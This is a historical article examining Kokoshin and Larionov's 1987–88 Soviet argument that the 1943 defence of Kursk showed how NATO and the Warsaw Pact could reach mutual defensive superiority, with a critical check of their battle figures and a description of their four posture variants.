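# The Battle of Kursk model and staged variants of mutual defensive posture

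## Two Soviet articles and the military standoff they addressed

The Battle of Kursk model is an argument about how two hostile military alliances could each become safe from attack by the other. Two Soviet analysts, Andrei Kokoshin and Valentin Larionov, developed it in two articles in 1987 and 1988. At that time the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with six Eastern European states, faced each other across a divided Germany. In the 1987 article, they used the battle of Kursk to argue that a prepared defence can beat a powerful offensive. In July 1943 the Red Army had stopped a massed German tank attack there from positions it had spent almost three months preparing. In the 1988 article, they described four variants of how both alliances might arrange their forces, ranging from readiness to attack at once to forces that could do little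 more than defend their own territory.

Both articles appeared in *Mirovaya ekonomika i mezhdunarodnye otnosheniya* (World Economy and International Relations), or MEMO, the journal of a research institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Kursk article is in no. 8 of 1987, on pages 32 to 40. That issue went to press on 17 July, and JPRS, an American government translation service, published the article in English in November in *World Economy & International Relations* (1987). The article on the four variants followed in no. 6 of 1988, on pages 23 to 31. The journal's index, IMEMO's *Authors by year*, lists it as "Confrontation of General Purpose Forces in the Context of Ensuring Strategic Stability". In Soviet usage, general purpose forces were the armed forces other than the strategic nuclear ones, and strategic stability meant a military balance that gives neither side a reason to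 strike first. Bellamy and Lahnstein (1990), in *The New Soviet Defensive Policy*, cite the same pages as extracts from *Problems of Preventing War*.

Kokoshin was a civilian, born in 1945, who trained as a radio electronics engineer before turning to the study of the United States. In the 1980s he was deputy director of the Academy's Institute for US and Canadian Studies. There he supervised a laboratory of artificial intelligence and mathematical modelling that built computer models of strategic stability, which soon passed to the General Staff, the military's central planning body. He also helped draw up a low-cost Soviet response to the American plan for a missile shield. In 1992 he became first deputy minister of defence of the new Russian state.

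Larionov was a general and military theorist. As a colonel he had co-written a 1962 Soviet book on strategy in the nuclear age, published in English as Sokolovskii, Belaev and colleagues' *Military Strategy* (1963). The book was one of the best-known statements of the doctrine that he and Kokoshin were now asking Soviet officers to rethink.

Both the partnership and the place of publication were unusual. Glantz (2014), in *Reagan and the Soviet Union*, writes that general staffs discuss strategy "within a tight cloak of secrecy", and outsiders have to reconstruct the debate from history journals and textbooks. Here a civilian and a general wrote about strategy together in an open journal of economics and foreign affairs, in an issue that also had articles on Brazil and Argentina, the Palestinian movement and the party system in Italy. They also told the officers directly that the belief that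 only a "decisive offensive" brings victory, though still current, no longer held for nuclear war, since there could be no victory in advancing across a dead zone.

### The standoff in Central Europe

In 1987 NATO had sixteen members and the Warsaw Pact seven. By 1984 the Soviet Union had set up four high commands to run a major war, one each for the Far East, the west, the south-west and the south. The western command, based at Legnica in Poland, controlled the Soviet forces in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, the troops of two military districts behind them, an air army and the Baltic Fleet. There was disagreement over how far these forces outweighed NATO's. In 1988 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gathered specialists to discuss the balance of forces, and one of the American papers was subtitled "Differing Perceptions of the Balance".

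The purpose of these forces is easier to establish. Between about 1977 and 1984 the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, reorganised them around a plan that Soviet officers called the theatre-strategic offensive. According to Glantz, air attacks would win control of the sky, with missile strikes on NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe if necessary. Groups of armies would then quickly break through the defences on many lines at once, and special armoured formations would advance through the gaps deep into the rear, with airborne troops landing ahead of them. In East Germany two entire tank armies had the task of making this deep advance.

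The plan called for speed so that Soviet and NATO troops would be mixed together over hundreds of kilometres, where NATO could not fire its short-range nuclear weapons without hitting its own side. The General Staff saw this as a way to keep a war in Europe from turning nuclear. Glantz traces the size of the army behind the plan to the memory of the German invasion of 1941, which persuaded Soviet leaders to accept almost any sacrifice for security.

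The same preparations looked like a plan of conquest from the western side of the border. *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization* (Kipp, 1990) reviews the evidence that Western planners had. Lecturers at the General Staff's academy in the mid-1970s taught that Soviet forces must be ready to meet a surprise attack. They also taught the advantages of attacking first, beginning with a massed surprise strike on the airfields that held most of the enemy's aircraft. Soviet troops had achieved surprise in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and in Afghanistan in December 1979.

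NATO relied on forward defence, which meant fighting for West German territory from the border onwards, and flexible response, which meant keeping a range of replies to an attack, from conventional fighting to nuclear war. In Kipp's account, the West had to choose between losing a conventional war and escalating to a nuclear one, both intolerable, and it used the threat of escalation to deter a conventional attack. A surprise assault would have slowed NATO's conventional response while hurrying its leaders towards a nuclear decision, so the uncertainty that helped to deter a war would have made it more dangerous once it began.

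Moscow had its own grievances, including the revival of the B-1B bomber and the decision to deploy the MX missile, both in 1981, the missile shield that President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983, and the Pershing II missiles that began to arrive in West Germany that November. Soviet leaders saw these steps as a bid for military superiority. NATO's exercise Able Archer, which rehearsed the outbreak of a nuclear war in November 1983, caused what Glantz calls a genuine war scare. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor, wrote in 1985 that the West was improving its conventional weapons and its methods of starting a war with them, and that Soviet military science was taking this into account. Each general staff saw the other's precautions as a threat and planned accordingly.

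Political scientists call this a security dilemma. A state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack, and arms in reply. The first state sees the reply as proof of hostility, and both end up less safe, although neither wanted a war.

The dilemma was severe in Central Europe for two reasons. First, defending and invading required largely the same equipment. Tank divisions ready to counterattack can also invade, and Bellamy and Lahnstein remark that forces for an immediate counteroffensive would in practice be indistinguishable from offensive ones. Second, surprise was valuable. Kipp argues that it had lost its military use between nuclear powers that could destroy each other anyway, but not in conventional war. A commander who expected to be attacked therefore had a reason to move early, and his opponent had a reason to fear that he would. Secrecy,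 ambiguous intelligence and ideology made calm judgement even harder, and prudent planners on both sides assumed the worst.

### Terms of the debate

By the mid-1980s, people were discussing several ways out of this position. The broadest was common security, the view that rivals are safe only when each also makes the other safe. This view applies the security dilemma to policy. If fear makes a rival dangerous, a country gains by reducing that fear. Researchers at the institute that published MEMO argued for this approach in the same issue as the Kursk article, writing that building up and refining weapons now made countries less secure.

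Reasonable sufficiency was the Soviet principle that forces should be no larger than defence requires. Kokoshin and Larionov applied it to conventional forces, which they argued had to be reduced to the level needed for "only defensive tasks". The principle does not set a clear limit on size, because how much a defender needs depends on what the other side has, and two cautious general staffs can each call a very large army sufficient. Glantz reports a long Soviet argument in the second half of the decade over what "reasonable sufficiency" meant.

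Non-offensive defence goes further, because it concerns the kind of force as well as the amount. It calls for forces that can defend their own territory but cannot invade another's. Minefields and fixed antitank positions can stop an invader but cannot conquer a country, whereas a tank division is useful for both defence and conquest. The idea came largely from Western Europe and North America, where politicians, officers and scholars had proposed several versions of it. JPRS translates the Soviet term as "nonprovocative defense". Anatoly Dobrynin, a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee, gave the Western proposals cautious approval in *Pravda* on 5 May 1987, calling them "a search in a prudent direction".

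All these ideas concern posture, meaning what a side builds, places and trains its forces to do, as distinct from what its leaders say they intend. Posture can also differ between the three levels of war that Soviet officers distinguished. The tactical level covers single fights, the operational level covers campaigns by armies and groups of armies (which the Soviets called fronts), and the strategic level covers the war as a whole. To illustrate the operational scale, Kipp quotes the Soviet theorist Vladimir Triandafillov, who reckoned in 1929 that a series of major operations might take territory 200 to 250 kilometres wide and deep within three to four weeks.

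The distinction matters because "defence" can describe very different conduct at each level. A government may have no wish for war, which makes its strategy defensive, while its generals plan to answer any attack by marching on the enemy's capital. Bellamy and Lahnstein describe the West as asking whether the new Soviet policy meant "defensive defense or offensive defense". The difference is between a counterattack, which is a local, tactical blow by a defender to win back lost ground, and a counteroffensive, which is a large operational or strategic attack by the side that was attacked first. Almost any army needs to be able to counterattack, but the ability to mount a counteroffensive alarms its neighbours.

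Deliberate defence, which the 1987 translation calls "premeditated defense", means choosing to defend first, from positions prepared in advance, despite being strong enough to attack. The Soviets chose this at Kursk, which is why the battle interested Kokoshin and Larionov more than the many in which an army defended because it was too weak to attack.

### The declarations of May 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, during an economic decline and an expensive arms race. At the party congress of February 1986 he said that, with modern weapons, no state could hope to protect itself by military and technical means alone. That June, the Warsaw Pact governments met in Budapest and proposed reductions in conventional forces that would make surprise attacks and offensive operations less likely. Two more detailed initiatives followed in May 1987, shortly before Kokoshin and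 Larionov's article went to press.

On 8 May, the Polish leadership proposed the Jaruzelski Plan, named after Poland's ruler, General Wojciech Jaruzelski. It covered only Central Europe. The two alliances would agree on which conventional weapons to gradually withdraw from the region and reduce, starting with the most powerful and accurate ones, which were best suited to a surprise attack. They would also change their military doctrines until each side could recognise the other's as exclusively defensive.

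On 29 May the leaders of the Warsaw Pact states, meeting in Berlin, signed a statement of their common military doctrine. They described it as strictly defensive, said its main task was to prevent both nuclear and conventional war, and declared the use of force to settle any dispute inadmissible. They also wanted to reduce armed forces and conventional weapons in Europe to a level at which each side could still defend itself but neither would have the means for a surprise attack or for offensive operations in general. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine*, they proposed that authoritative spokesmen of the Warsaw Pact and NATO meet to discuss their doctrines.

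Western governments were unsure how to interpret this, partly because the two sides used the word "doctrine" differently. For the US Joint Chiefs of Staff it meant the principles that guide military forces in action. The Soviet term was much broader. Its political side covered who the enemy was, how likely a war was and what it would be about, while its military-technical side covered how to prepare for the war and fight it. According to Kipp, the open emphasis on defence and on preventing war was new in 1987. Older Soviet definitions of doctrine began with the aims and character of a possible war, but the definition that Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov gave that July began with preventing one. Some Western observers dismissed the change as propaganda. Others were hopeful but waited to see whether the forces themselves would change, which was reasonable because rebuilding an army takes far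 longer than rewriting a declaration.

Kokoshin and Larionov treated the declaration as a commitment with practical consequences. They considered its sentence about surprise attack the most telling because it extended the defensive principle to strategy and tactics. An exclusively defensive doctrine, they wrote, required corresponding measures in the size and structure of the armed forces, their weapons and deployment, troop training and military planning. An opponent can observe most of these, at least in part, without having to trust anyone's word.

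## The defence of Kursk in 1943 and what the authors drew from it

After destroying a German army at Stalingrad, the Soviets advanced far to the west. In February and March 1943 Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, who commanded the German armies in the south, counterattacked and retook Kharkov and Belgorod. The Soviet troops around the Russian city of Kursk now held a salient, a westward bulge in the front line about 250 km from north to south, with Germans on three sides. Then the spring thaw turned the roads to mud, and both armies stopped to rebuild.

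Germany no longer had the strength to attack along the whole front, and its commanders disagreed about what to do instead. Kokoshin and Larionov recount the dispute in the article that JPRS translated. General Alfred Jodl and Admiral Karl Dönitz vaguely hoped to exhaust the Red Army by defending and then make peace with Moscow. Manstein wanted to let the Soviets advance and then destroy their southern wing. Hitler refused to risk losing the Donbass and the resources of Ukraine, and decided to attack the salient.

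The plan, Operation Citadel, was for two tank forces to break into the base of the salient from north and south, meet east of Kursk within two days and complete the operation by the end of the fourth day. Hitler signed the order on 15 April and meant to attack in early May. He then postponed the attack several times, mainly to wait for the new Tiger and Panther tanks, and it began on 5 July.

### The decision to defend first

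Marshal Georgy Zhukov, Stalin's deputy supreme commander, guessed the German plan before Hitler signed it. On 8 April he reported from Kursk that the Germans would attack the salient from both sides. Decoded German radio traffic and a spy network in Switzerland helped Soviet intelligence. Remson and Anderson (2000), in *Mine and Countermine Operations in the Battle of Kursk*, a study for the US Army, consider this help unnecessary, since the salient was the obvious target and the double envelopment was the Germans' favourite form of attack. Zhukov advised against attacking first. He wrote that it would be better to "wear the enemy out in defensive action, destroy his tanks", and then bring up fresh reserves for a general offensive.

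Stalin at first wanted to attack. The Red Army had the larger force, and its defences had given way in the summers of 1941 and 1942. The commanders in the salient also disagreed among themselves. Two army groups held it, the Central Front in the north and the Voronezh Front in the south. General S. P. Ivanov, the Voronezh Front's chief of staff in 1943, recalled in an article in Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Military History Journal* (1983) that they had a choice for the first time. By his account, the Central Front's staff proposed to hit the German forces around Orel before they were ready, while his own front favoured an "intentional defensive".

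At a meeting on 12 April, supreme headquarters decided on a rigid defence followed by a general offensive. It kept the plan for an earlier offensive in reserve in case the Germans did not attack soon. Ivanov treats the defensive and offensive operations as parts of a single plan, so choosing deliberate defence meant deciding which would come first.

Kokoshin and Larionov give intelligence much of the credit for the victory. They cite the wartime chief of the General Staff, Alexander Vasilevsky, who wrote that it had established where the Germans would attack, with what forces and when. This is somewhat overstated, because Hitler changed the date so often that it was unsettled for most of the spring. Zhukov later admitted that the Soviet command had expected the heavier attack in the north, when the stronger German forces were in the south. It had therefore given the Central Front in the north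 41 infantry divisions and the Voronezh Front in the south only 35.

### How the defence worked

The Red Army then had almost three months to build, which Kokoshin and Larionov call "a luxury which the army had obtained only once throughout the war". By June more than 300,000 civilians were helping. Eight belts of defences ran one behind another to a depth of up to 300 km according to the 1987 article, or about 250 km according to Remson and Anderson. The armies at the front held the first three belts, which were roughly 15 km apart. The next three belonged to the Central and Voronezh Fronts, the seventh belonged to the reserves east of the salient, and the eighth followed the east bank of the Don. The fighting never reached the last five belts.

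Each belt consisted of battalion areas about 2 km wide and almost as deep, with two or three lines of trenches. Outposts in front forced an attacker to deploy early, and their men could then withdraw under cover to the main line. Kokoshin and Larionov's average of up to 170 km of trenches per division looks too high. Remson and Anderson give a total of about 6,000 km for the three army belts, or about 80 km for each of the roughly 76 rifle divisions in the two fronts. Even the highest total they mention, 10,000 km, is only about 130 km per division.

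The digging was mainly meant to stop tanks. The basic element was the antitank strong point, which Glantz (1986) describes in detail in *Soviet Defensive Tactics at Kursk, July 1943*. It usually had four to six antitank guns, six to nine antitank rifles and several machine guns, supported by infantry and mine-laying engineers. A division had nine to twelve strong points, spread through the whole depth of its position and massed on likely tank routes, so a tank that got past one came under fire from the next. Commanders could join two or three strong points into a larger antitank region.

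Minefields held the attackers under this fire. Engineers left unmined strips between the fields so that a tank crew that had crossed one field would think it was through the mines. Machine guns covered the mines to keep German engineers from clearing them, and antitank guns covered any lanes they cleared. Kokoshin and Larionov write that the Central Front laid up to 400,000 mines and other explosive devices between April and June. This is consistent with Remson and Anderson's count for the army belts of both fronts, about 504,000 antitank and 439,000 antipersonnel mines. According to Glantz, 1,000 antitank mines in one division's sector destroyed or disabled 17 of the 40 tanks in the first German assault.

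During the battle, small detachments of engineers drove trucks of mines to threatened places and laid about 90,000 more in front of the advancing Germans, often without time to bury them. Remson and Anderson judge these mines much more effective than the earlier ones because they were directly in the path of the attack.

The 1987 article also reports up to 23 antitank guns per kilometre of front, which is correct only as a maximum. The Soviet 13th Army, which held the 32 km where the command expected the main attack, had 23.7 guns per kilometre. The other eight armies in the front line had between 3.5 and 12.4. Even these densities were high compared with late 1942, when two to five was usual.

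The standard 45 mm infantry antitank gun could not pierce the front armour of the new German tanks, so crews learned to wait until the tanks were close and then fire at their sides. The Red Army also formed antitank brigades of 60 to 72 guns, which it could move quickly by truck. Soviet planners reckoned that one brigade could stop a German tank division, but might lose most of its guns if the division had Tigers.

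Large mobile reserves waited behind the belts. Each front had a tank army, and a third army group, the Steppe Front, was positioned east of the salient with more than 500,000 men and about 1,500 tanks. It had orders to counterattack if the Germans broke through, or to hold a line across the base of the salient if things went badly. Once the German attack had stopped, it was to join the general offensive as one of the main forces. The Germans knew there was armour to the east but badly underestimated how much.

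### The German attack

The Germans attacked early on 5 July, a few hours after a massive Soviet bombardment of their positions. In the north they used infantry to open gaps for the tanks. Crow (1985), in *An Operational Level Analysis of Soviet Armored Formations in the Deliberate Defense*, compares this to a First World War battle, with enormous casualties for little ground. By the end of the third day the Germans had fought their way into the second belt. There the Soviet divisions retreating from the first belt joined fresh ones from the rear, and the three corps of a tank army came up behind them. By 12 July the advance had stopped after at most 12 km.

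In the south, Manstein attacked with tanks in front, in groups of 50 to 100. They broke through the first belt on the first day, and by that evening the Voronezh Front had committed almost all its operational reserves. By 8 July the strongest German corps had also passed the second belt, and on 11 July it was in the third, 3 km from the town of Prokhorovka.

Kokoshin and Larionov put the greatest depth of the German advance here at 35 km, which is about right. In the same paragraph, according to the JPRS translation, they also write that the Germans could not break through beyond "the first army defensive line", and that the battle proved the defence invincible. But the belts were about 15 km apart, so an advance of 35 km would have reached the third. Glantz confirms that the Germans penetrated the Soviet tactical defences in two sectors. In his view the belts were still effective, because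 German armour had to fight through the kind of troops it had previously swept aside, and was too weak to beat the Soviet reserves when it reached them. This more modest claim fits the facts better than invincibility does.

In the north, where the Soviets had correctly predicted the main attack, one army held 32 km with almost 24 antitank guns per kilometre. In the south, the army that faced the main attack held 60 km with nine per kilometre, and the Germans got almost three times as far. The southern attack was also stronger and used different tactics, so gun density cannot be the whole explanation. But the Soviets could build their best defences on only a small part of the front, so choosing the right part mattered a great deal.

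The fighting in the south peaked on 12 July at Prokhorovka. The 1987 article describes it as the biggest tank battle in history, involving up to 1,200 tanks and self-propelled guns, in which Soviet troops finally halted a German force of "roughly equal strength". Newer counts give the Germans about 294 tanks and assault guns and the Soviets about 616. The Germans had between 43 and 80 of theirs destroyed or damaged and the Soviets about 340, but the Soviets still kept the Germans out of Prokhorovka.

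The correction matters to the argument because Prokhorovka was a Soviet attack. The 5th Guards Tank Army, which had driven more than 300 km from the reserve in three days, advanced on the German corps over ground its commanders had not been able to scout. It had twice as many tanks as the corps and lost at least four times as many. This is decent evidence that attacking was harder than defending, although here the Germans benefited. It is weaker evidence for a defence based on guns and mines, since the Soviets relied on a tank army at the most dangerous moment.

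### The counteroffensives

On the same day, 12 July, the Soviets began Operation Kutuzov, an offensive against the German forces around Orel, north of the salient. It threatened the rear of the army that had just attacked Kursk from the north. Hitler soon called off Citadel, partly because the Allies had landed in Sicily and he needed troops for Italy. On 3 August the Soviets opened Operation Rumyantsev in the south, and by 23 August they had taken its targets, Belgorod and Kharkov. For these offensives they had about 2.5 million men and 7,360 tanks, against 940,000 German soldiers and 3,250 tanks. The Red Army then advanced towards the Dnieper and did not lose the initiative again.

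Kokoshin and Larionov mention the advance to the Dnieper in their opening paragraph as the culmination of the turning point in the war, but their account of the fighting ends at Prokhorovka. They had reason to stop there, since they wanted to know whether a prepared line could hold against massed armour, and by 12 July the answer was clear. But leaving out the offensive changes what Kursk is an example of. Glantz calls the Soviet defence "meaningless" unless it is viewed together with the offensive that followed, and Ivanov, who helped to run the battle, describes it the same way. A NATO officer who knew the whole story would have seen an army that defended for a week and then advanced for months. Kokoshin and Larionov addressed this openly a year later by making Kursk, including the counteroffensive, the second of their four variants.

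### The argument of 1987

The article moves between history, doctrine and current proposals, but its reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. At Kursk the stronger side chose to defend first, and it stopped one of the most powerful tank attacks of the war.
2. It could do so because antitank guns, mines and obstacles had caught up with the tank, as machine guns had caught up with infantry in the First World War.
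3. The same thing has happened again since 1945, most clearly in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.
4. A thoroughly prepared positional defence can therefore hold against a very strong attack.
5. If both alliances made large cuts in their forces, each side's defence could become clearly stronger than the other's attack.

The last step describes a condition this account calls mutual defensive superiority, in which both sides could feel secure without relying on nuclear weapons and neither would need to be weak.

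Kokoshin and Larionov start from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that defence is the stronger form of war, because holding something is easier than taking it. In a passage they quote in a note, Clausewitz adds that all the time an attacker wastes helps the defender, who will "reap where he has not sown". The usual inference was that the weaker side should defend, since it needs the help. Kokoshin and Larionov argue that a strong army can use these advantages too. They add that Kursk was the first time in history that the more powerful side had done so, but their argument does not depend on this sweeping claim.

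Comparing Kursk with the German invasion of 1941 supports the second step of the argument better than Kursk does alone. In 1941 the Red Army had expected to carry the fighting onto enemy territory at once. It had hardly studied large-scale defence and was short of antitank weapons, and the German tanks broke through. Two years later the Germans used the same methods against a prepared defence and failed. The comparison is imperfect, because by then the Red Army had also gained experience and a large advantage in numbers.

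### Svechin and the case for strategic defence

Kokoshin and Larionov write that earlier Soviet theorists had studied strategic defence thoroughly, and they name Alexander Svechin first. Svechin, a former tsarist general who taught at the Red Army's academy, distinguished in the 1920s between a strategy of destruction, which aims to defeat the enemy with a rapid series of blows, and a strategy of attrition, which wears the enemy down over a long war through limited operations and economic and political pressure. A war of attrition can begin on the defensive, with the defender giving up ground to gain time to mobilise, and Svechin thought the Soviet Union was large enough to do this. His opponents, who wanted the army to prepare for deep offensives, treated the idea as defeatism. He was shot in 1938 during Stalin's purges.

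Kokoshin returned to Svechin in an article of his own in January 1988, which also appeared in MEMO and in a JPRS translation. He writes that Svechin's school was "crushed and vilified" in the late 1920s, and traces the disasters of 1941 partly to that. At a conference of the Red Army's senior commanders in December 1940, the report on defence did not go beyond the operations of a single army. When the Germans invaded, the Soviet front line followed almost every bend of the state border, because the slogan was not to yield an inch of land. This made the line longer and left large forces where the Germans could easily surround them. Kokoshin complains that Soviet historians after the war wrote mainly about the offensives of 1943 to 1945 and often ignored the consequences of the earlier mistakes.

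Svechin gave the authors a respectable Soviet precedent, which was useful when they were asking officers to give up a long-standing belief in the offensive. But his theory only partly fits their proposal. Svechin's defender gives up territory to gain time, while the defenders at Kursk held prepared lines and gave up very little. West Germany had to fight from its border onwards, so it could not give up territory for time at all.

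### Kokoshin's theory of alternating phases

The January 1988 article also puts Kursk into a longer history. Kokoshin argues that the advantage had shifted back and forth between offence and defence over the previous 200 years or so. Neither had a clear advantage in the Seven Years' War in the mid-eighteenth century. Offence dominated under Napoleon and in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, defence dominated in the First World War, and offence dominated again in the Second. The causes were mostly technical, but a new weapon changed war only once armies had it in large numbers. Machine guns, for example, were too few to make much difference in the Boer War but had a great effect when armies used masses of them in the First World War.

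Commanders often misjudged which phase they were in. Kokoshin quotes Svechin's remark that before 1914 the military world had fallen into "an offensive hysteria", just when defence was about to prevail. In May 1940 the British, French, Belgian and Dutch armies made the opposite mistake. They kept only 15 per cent of their troops in reserve, while the Germans kept 31 per cent, and they spread their forces along a wide front with too little depth to stop a breakthrough.

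Kursk is an exception in this scheme. Each phase had exceptions, such as the Russian strategic defence against Napoleon in 1812 or General Brusilov's successful offensive in 1916. Kokoshin thinks they deserve study because an exception in one phase can become the rule in the next. On this view, the prepared defence that beat tanks in 1943 was an early sign of a period in which such defences would generally win.

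The idea is suggestive, but hard to test. It rests on half a dozen large wars, and each has exceptions that support different conclusions. One can tell only afterwards which exceptions were early signs of a new phase. The defence of 1812, for example, did not begin a defensive phase, since Kokoshin himself counts the next war on his list as a victory for the offensive.

Kokoshin is also more cautious about the present than in the 1987 article. Following Marshal Ogarkov, he writes that modern antitank and antiaircraft weapons had brought offence and defence roughly into balance, but that this could not last if the arms race continued. New conventional weapons were approaching weapons of mass destruction in their effects, and their longer range would expose large areas behind the front to attack at once. Armies also valued surprise more than ever, and he notes that the requirements of surprise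 largely contradict those of strategic stability. The advantages of defence that he and Larionov had described therefore offered an opportunity for arms reductions that new weapons might soon remove.

### The 1973 war as evidence

Both articles rely on the war of October 1973, in which Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Kokoshin and Larionov state, without naming a source, that guided missiles caused more than half of the aircraft losses and up to 70 per cent of the tank losses. In January 1988 Kokoshin wrote that the two sides had lost at least half of their tanks and aircraft within a few days. Neither claim confirms the other, because the first concerns the cause of the losses and the second the share of weapons lost.

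The war gives mixed support. Egypt opened it by crossing the Suez Canal and overrunning most of the Israeli forts on the other side. Its infantry then beat off Israeli tanks with portable antitank missiles, while antiaircraft missiles kept the Israeli air force away. The missiles were tactically defensive, but they protected ground that Egypt had just seized by breaking through a line prepared in advance. On the Golan Heights, a small Israeli force behind minefields and an antitank ditch held off a much larger Syrian one until reserves arrived. This is closer to what the authors had in mind, although the defenders relied mainly on tanks firing from prepared positions.

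The war therefore supports the view that infantry with cheap missiles could stop unsupported tanks, which surprised many officers at the time. At the operational level, the defensive line held on one front but not on the other. Kokoshin himself observes that attackers could adapt by supplementing their tanks and aircraft with helicopters carrying antitank missiles and with weapons to suppress the defender's missiles.

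### How far the battle supports the conclusion

German accounts attribute the Soviet victory at Kursk to overwhelming numbers, and Soviet accounts to superior doctrine. Crow assessed both explanations and concluded that the Soviets had prepared superbly but handled their armoured forces less well than expected during the fighting. The question matters for the 1987 argument because, if numbers decided the battle, it is a poor guide to what two equal alliances could expect.

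Kokoshin and Larionov describe the German forces in detail, with 50 divisions, about 1,200 tanks and assault guns in the north and 1,500 in the south, and these figures agree with Western ones. For their own side they list the tank armies but give no totals, and write only that the Red Army had "no fewer forces than the Wehrmacht". Current estimates for the defensive phase, with the Soviet reserves included, are as follows:

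| | German | Soviet |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 780,900 | 1,910,361 |
| Tanks and assault guns | 2,928 | 5,128 |
| Guns and mortars | 9,966 | 25,013 |
| Men killed, wounded or missing | 54,182 | 177,847 |
| Tanks and assault guns destroyed | 252–323 | 1,614–1,956 |

The defender had about 2.4 times as many men as the attacker, 2.5 times as many guns and 1.75 times as many tanks. Remson and Anderson take similar totals for the Soviet side from Soviet histories. Some of those histories were in print well before 1987, so the authors could have given the Soviet totals.

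The authors write that the Germans had an advantage of 12 to 1 in men and 11 to 1 in tanks and assault guns where they attacked in the north. It is hard to see how this could be right, since the 13th Army alone had 11 infantry divisions and six tank brigades or regiments on its 32 km of front, and the whole attacking German force had 16 divisions. If the ratios hold at all, they could hold only for a short stretch of front at the moment of the assault.

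The losses are also hard to reconcile with their description of defence as "the most economical method of operations". The Soviets lost more than three times as many men as the Germans during Citadel, and at least five times as many tanks. They could sustain these losses because they could replace the men and tanks. According to Remson and Anderson, the Red Army grew by a million men in the first half of 1943 while the German army shrank by 100,000, and the Red Army was also receiving more than twice as many tanks and self-propelled guns as the Germans. The defence succeeded, but a side without such resources might have run out of reserves first.

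The Soviets had other advantages that a defender cannot count on. They knew roughly where the attack would come, and Hitler's delays gave them two extra months to prepare. They were also about to launch their own offensive, which is why they had tank armies close behind the front. These armies helped to stop the Germans in both sectors. No part of the Kursk defence that faced a main attack held with trenches, mines and antitank guns alone, so we cannot learn from the battle how a force without large armoured reserves would have done.

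Kokoshin and Larionov had an answer to some of this. Under their proposal the attacker would also give up many of its tanks, and a defender who faces a smaller attack needs smaller reserves. That is reasonable, but it applies to two reduced forces of similar size, whereas at Kursk both forces were enormous and one was much larger.

The battle refutes the belief that massed armour will always break through. Every large German summer offensive from 1939 to 1942 had succeeded at first, and the one at Kursk in July 1943 was the first to be stopped before it broke through. In their most careful statement of their conclusion, the authors claim little more than this. They write that Kursk removes the doubt whether a thoroughly prepared defence can withstand a powerful attack, provided the defender has enough antitank forces of various kinds, is well organised and decides in time not to attack. Mutual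 defensive superiority requires more, because both sides would at the same time need defences that could hold without a large advantage in numbers.

The authors also warn that there can be "no direct analogies" between Kursk and a non-offensive defence in Central Europe. The Red Army built its defences during a war and for its own reasons, whereas the two alliances would reshape their forces in peacetime, by agreement and under inspection. They would have far longer to prepare than the Red Army's three months. But the defender would lose the best advantage it had at Kursk, where it had a good idea of where the attack would come and could leave other sectors thinly held. Inspectors could replace some of that knowledge by reporting where the other side was gathering its tanks, if they did so before the tanks moved.

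## The four variants of the 1988 article

In 1987 Kokoshin and Larionov argued that two alliances would be safer if each side's defence were clearly stronger than the other's attack, but they left open how the alliances would have to arrange their forces. In June 1988 Kokoshin and Larionov took up this question and described four variants. In each variant both sides adopt the same posture, and the variants differ mainly in how far a country would go in reply to an attack. The postures range from invading the attacker at once to being able only to hold ground and win back a village or a hill.

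Two English summaries of the variants appeared in 1990. Glantz's *The Nature and Contemporary Implications of Soviet Military Strategy* (1990) gives each variant a paragraph, and Bellamy and Lahnstein give each a line. Both credit "Soviet analysts" without naming Kokoshin and Larionov in the text, but they list the variants in the same order, and Bellamy and Lahnstein's notes cite the pages of the 1988 article. The summaries broadly agree on the last three variants and differ on the first. Neither lists the troops and supplies each variant requires, though much of this follows from the task.

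| Variant | Reply to an attack | What an opponent sees in peacetime | Where a war would end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Immediate counteroffensive | Invade the attacker at once | Full-strength tank forces close to the border | On either side's territory | Europe before 1914; the Cold War |
| 2. Defence, then invasion | Hold prepared lines, then invade | Fortifications, with large tank forces behind them | On the attacker's territory | Kursk, 1943 |
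| 3. Expulsion only | Drive the invader out and stop at the border | Fortifications, with smaller mobile forces and limited supplies | At the old border | Khalkhin Gol, 1939; the later part of the Korean War |
| 4. Tactical defence only | Hold, with small local counterattacks | Fortifications, mines and antitank weapons, but no large tank forces | Wherever the attack stalls, probably near the border | None in either summary |

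According to Glantz, the variants differ mainly in the balance of forces between the sides and in what each side intends. An opponent can estimate the balance by counting, but not the intentions, so the more a variant depends on intentions, the less reassuring it is.

### Immediate counteroffensive

Bellamy and Lahnstein describe a country that answers an attack with an immediate counteroffensive, and they assume that nobody invades until somebody else has attacked. Glantz describes two coalitions with strong forces built for attack, each of which intends to move the fighting quickly onto the other's territory. Either or both may intend to strike first, and each suspects the other of planning to.

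In practice, both descriptions require the same army. An immediate reply leaves no time to call up reservists or bring divisions across a continent by rail. The tank and motorised divisions must therefore be close to full strength in peacetime and stand near the border, with fuel, ammunition and bridging equipment at hand. Aircraft must be ready to attack enemy airfields within hours. The troops practise breakthroughs and river crossings, and their staffs plan campaigns along the enemy's roads. Wide minefields on their own side of the border would obstruct their advance.

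An army that planned to attack first would need all the same things. An opponent could count every tank and fuel depot without learning whether they were meant for a first strike or a response to one. Bellamy and Lahnstein therefore treat the two kinds of force as indistinguishable in practice, even though the variant appears on a list of defensive strategies.

The historical examples are Europe before the First World War and, by the Soviets' own account, the Cold War. Within about three weeks in August 1914, Germany invaded Belgium and France, France attacked into Alsace and Lorraine, and Russia invaded East Prussia. Each government told its people that it was defending them. By including the Cold War, the Soviets made a significant admission that their tank armies in East Germany were built to attack. The example fits NATO less well, because its aircraft and missiles could strike far behind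 the border, but under forward defence its ground forces had no plan to march on Moscow.

The Soviet experience of 1941 suggests how such a posture can fail even as a defence. Glantz quotes the Soviet theorist V. R. Lobov, who criticised the pre-war plans for relying on a limited covering force to repel the first blow while the main army deployed for a decisive offensive on enemy territory. The planners did not consider a long strategic defence, and they assumed the enemy would begin with only part of his forces, but Germany had already mobilised.

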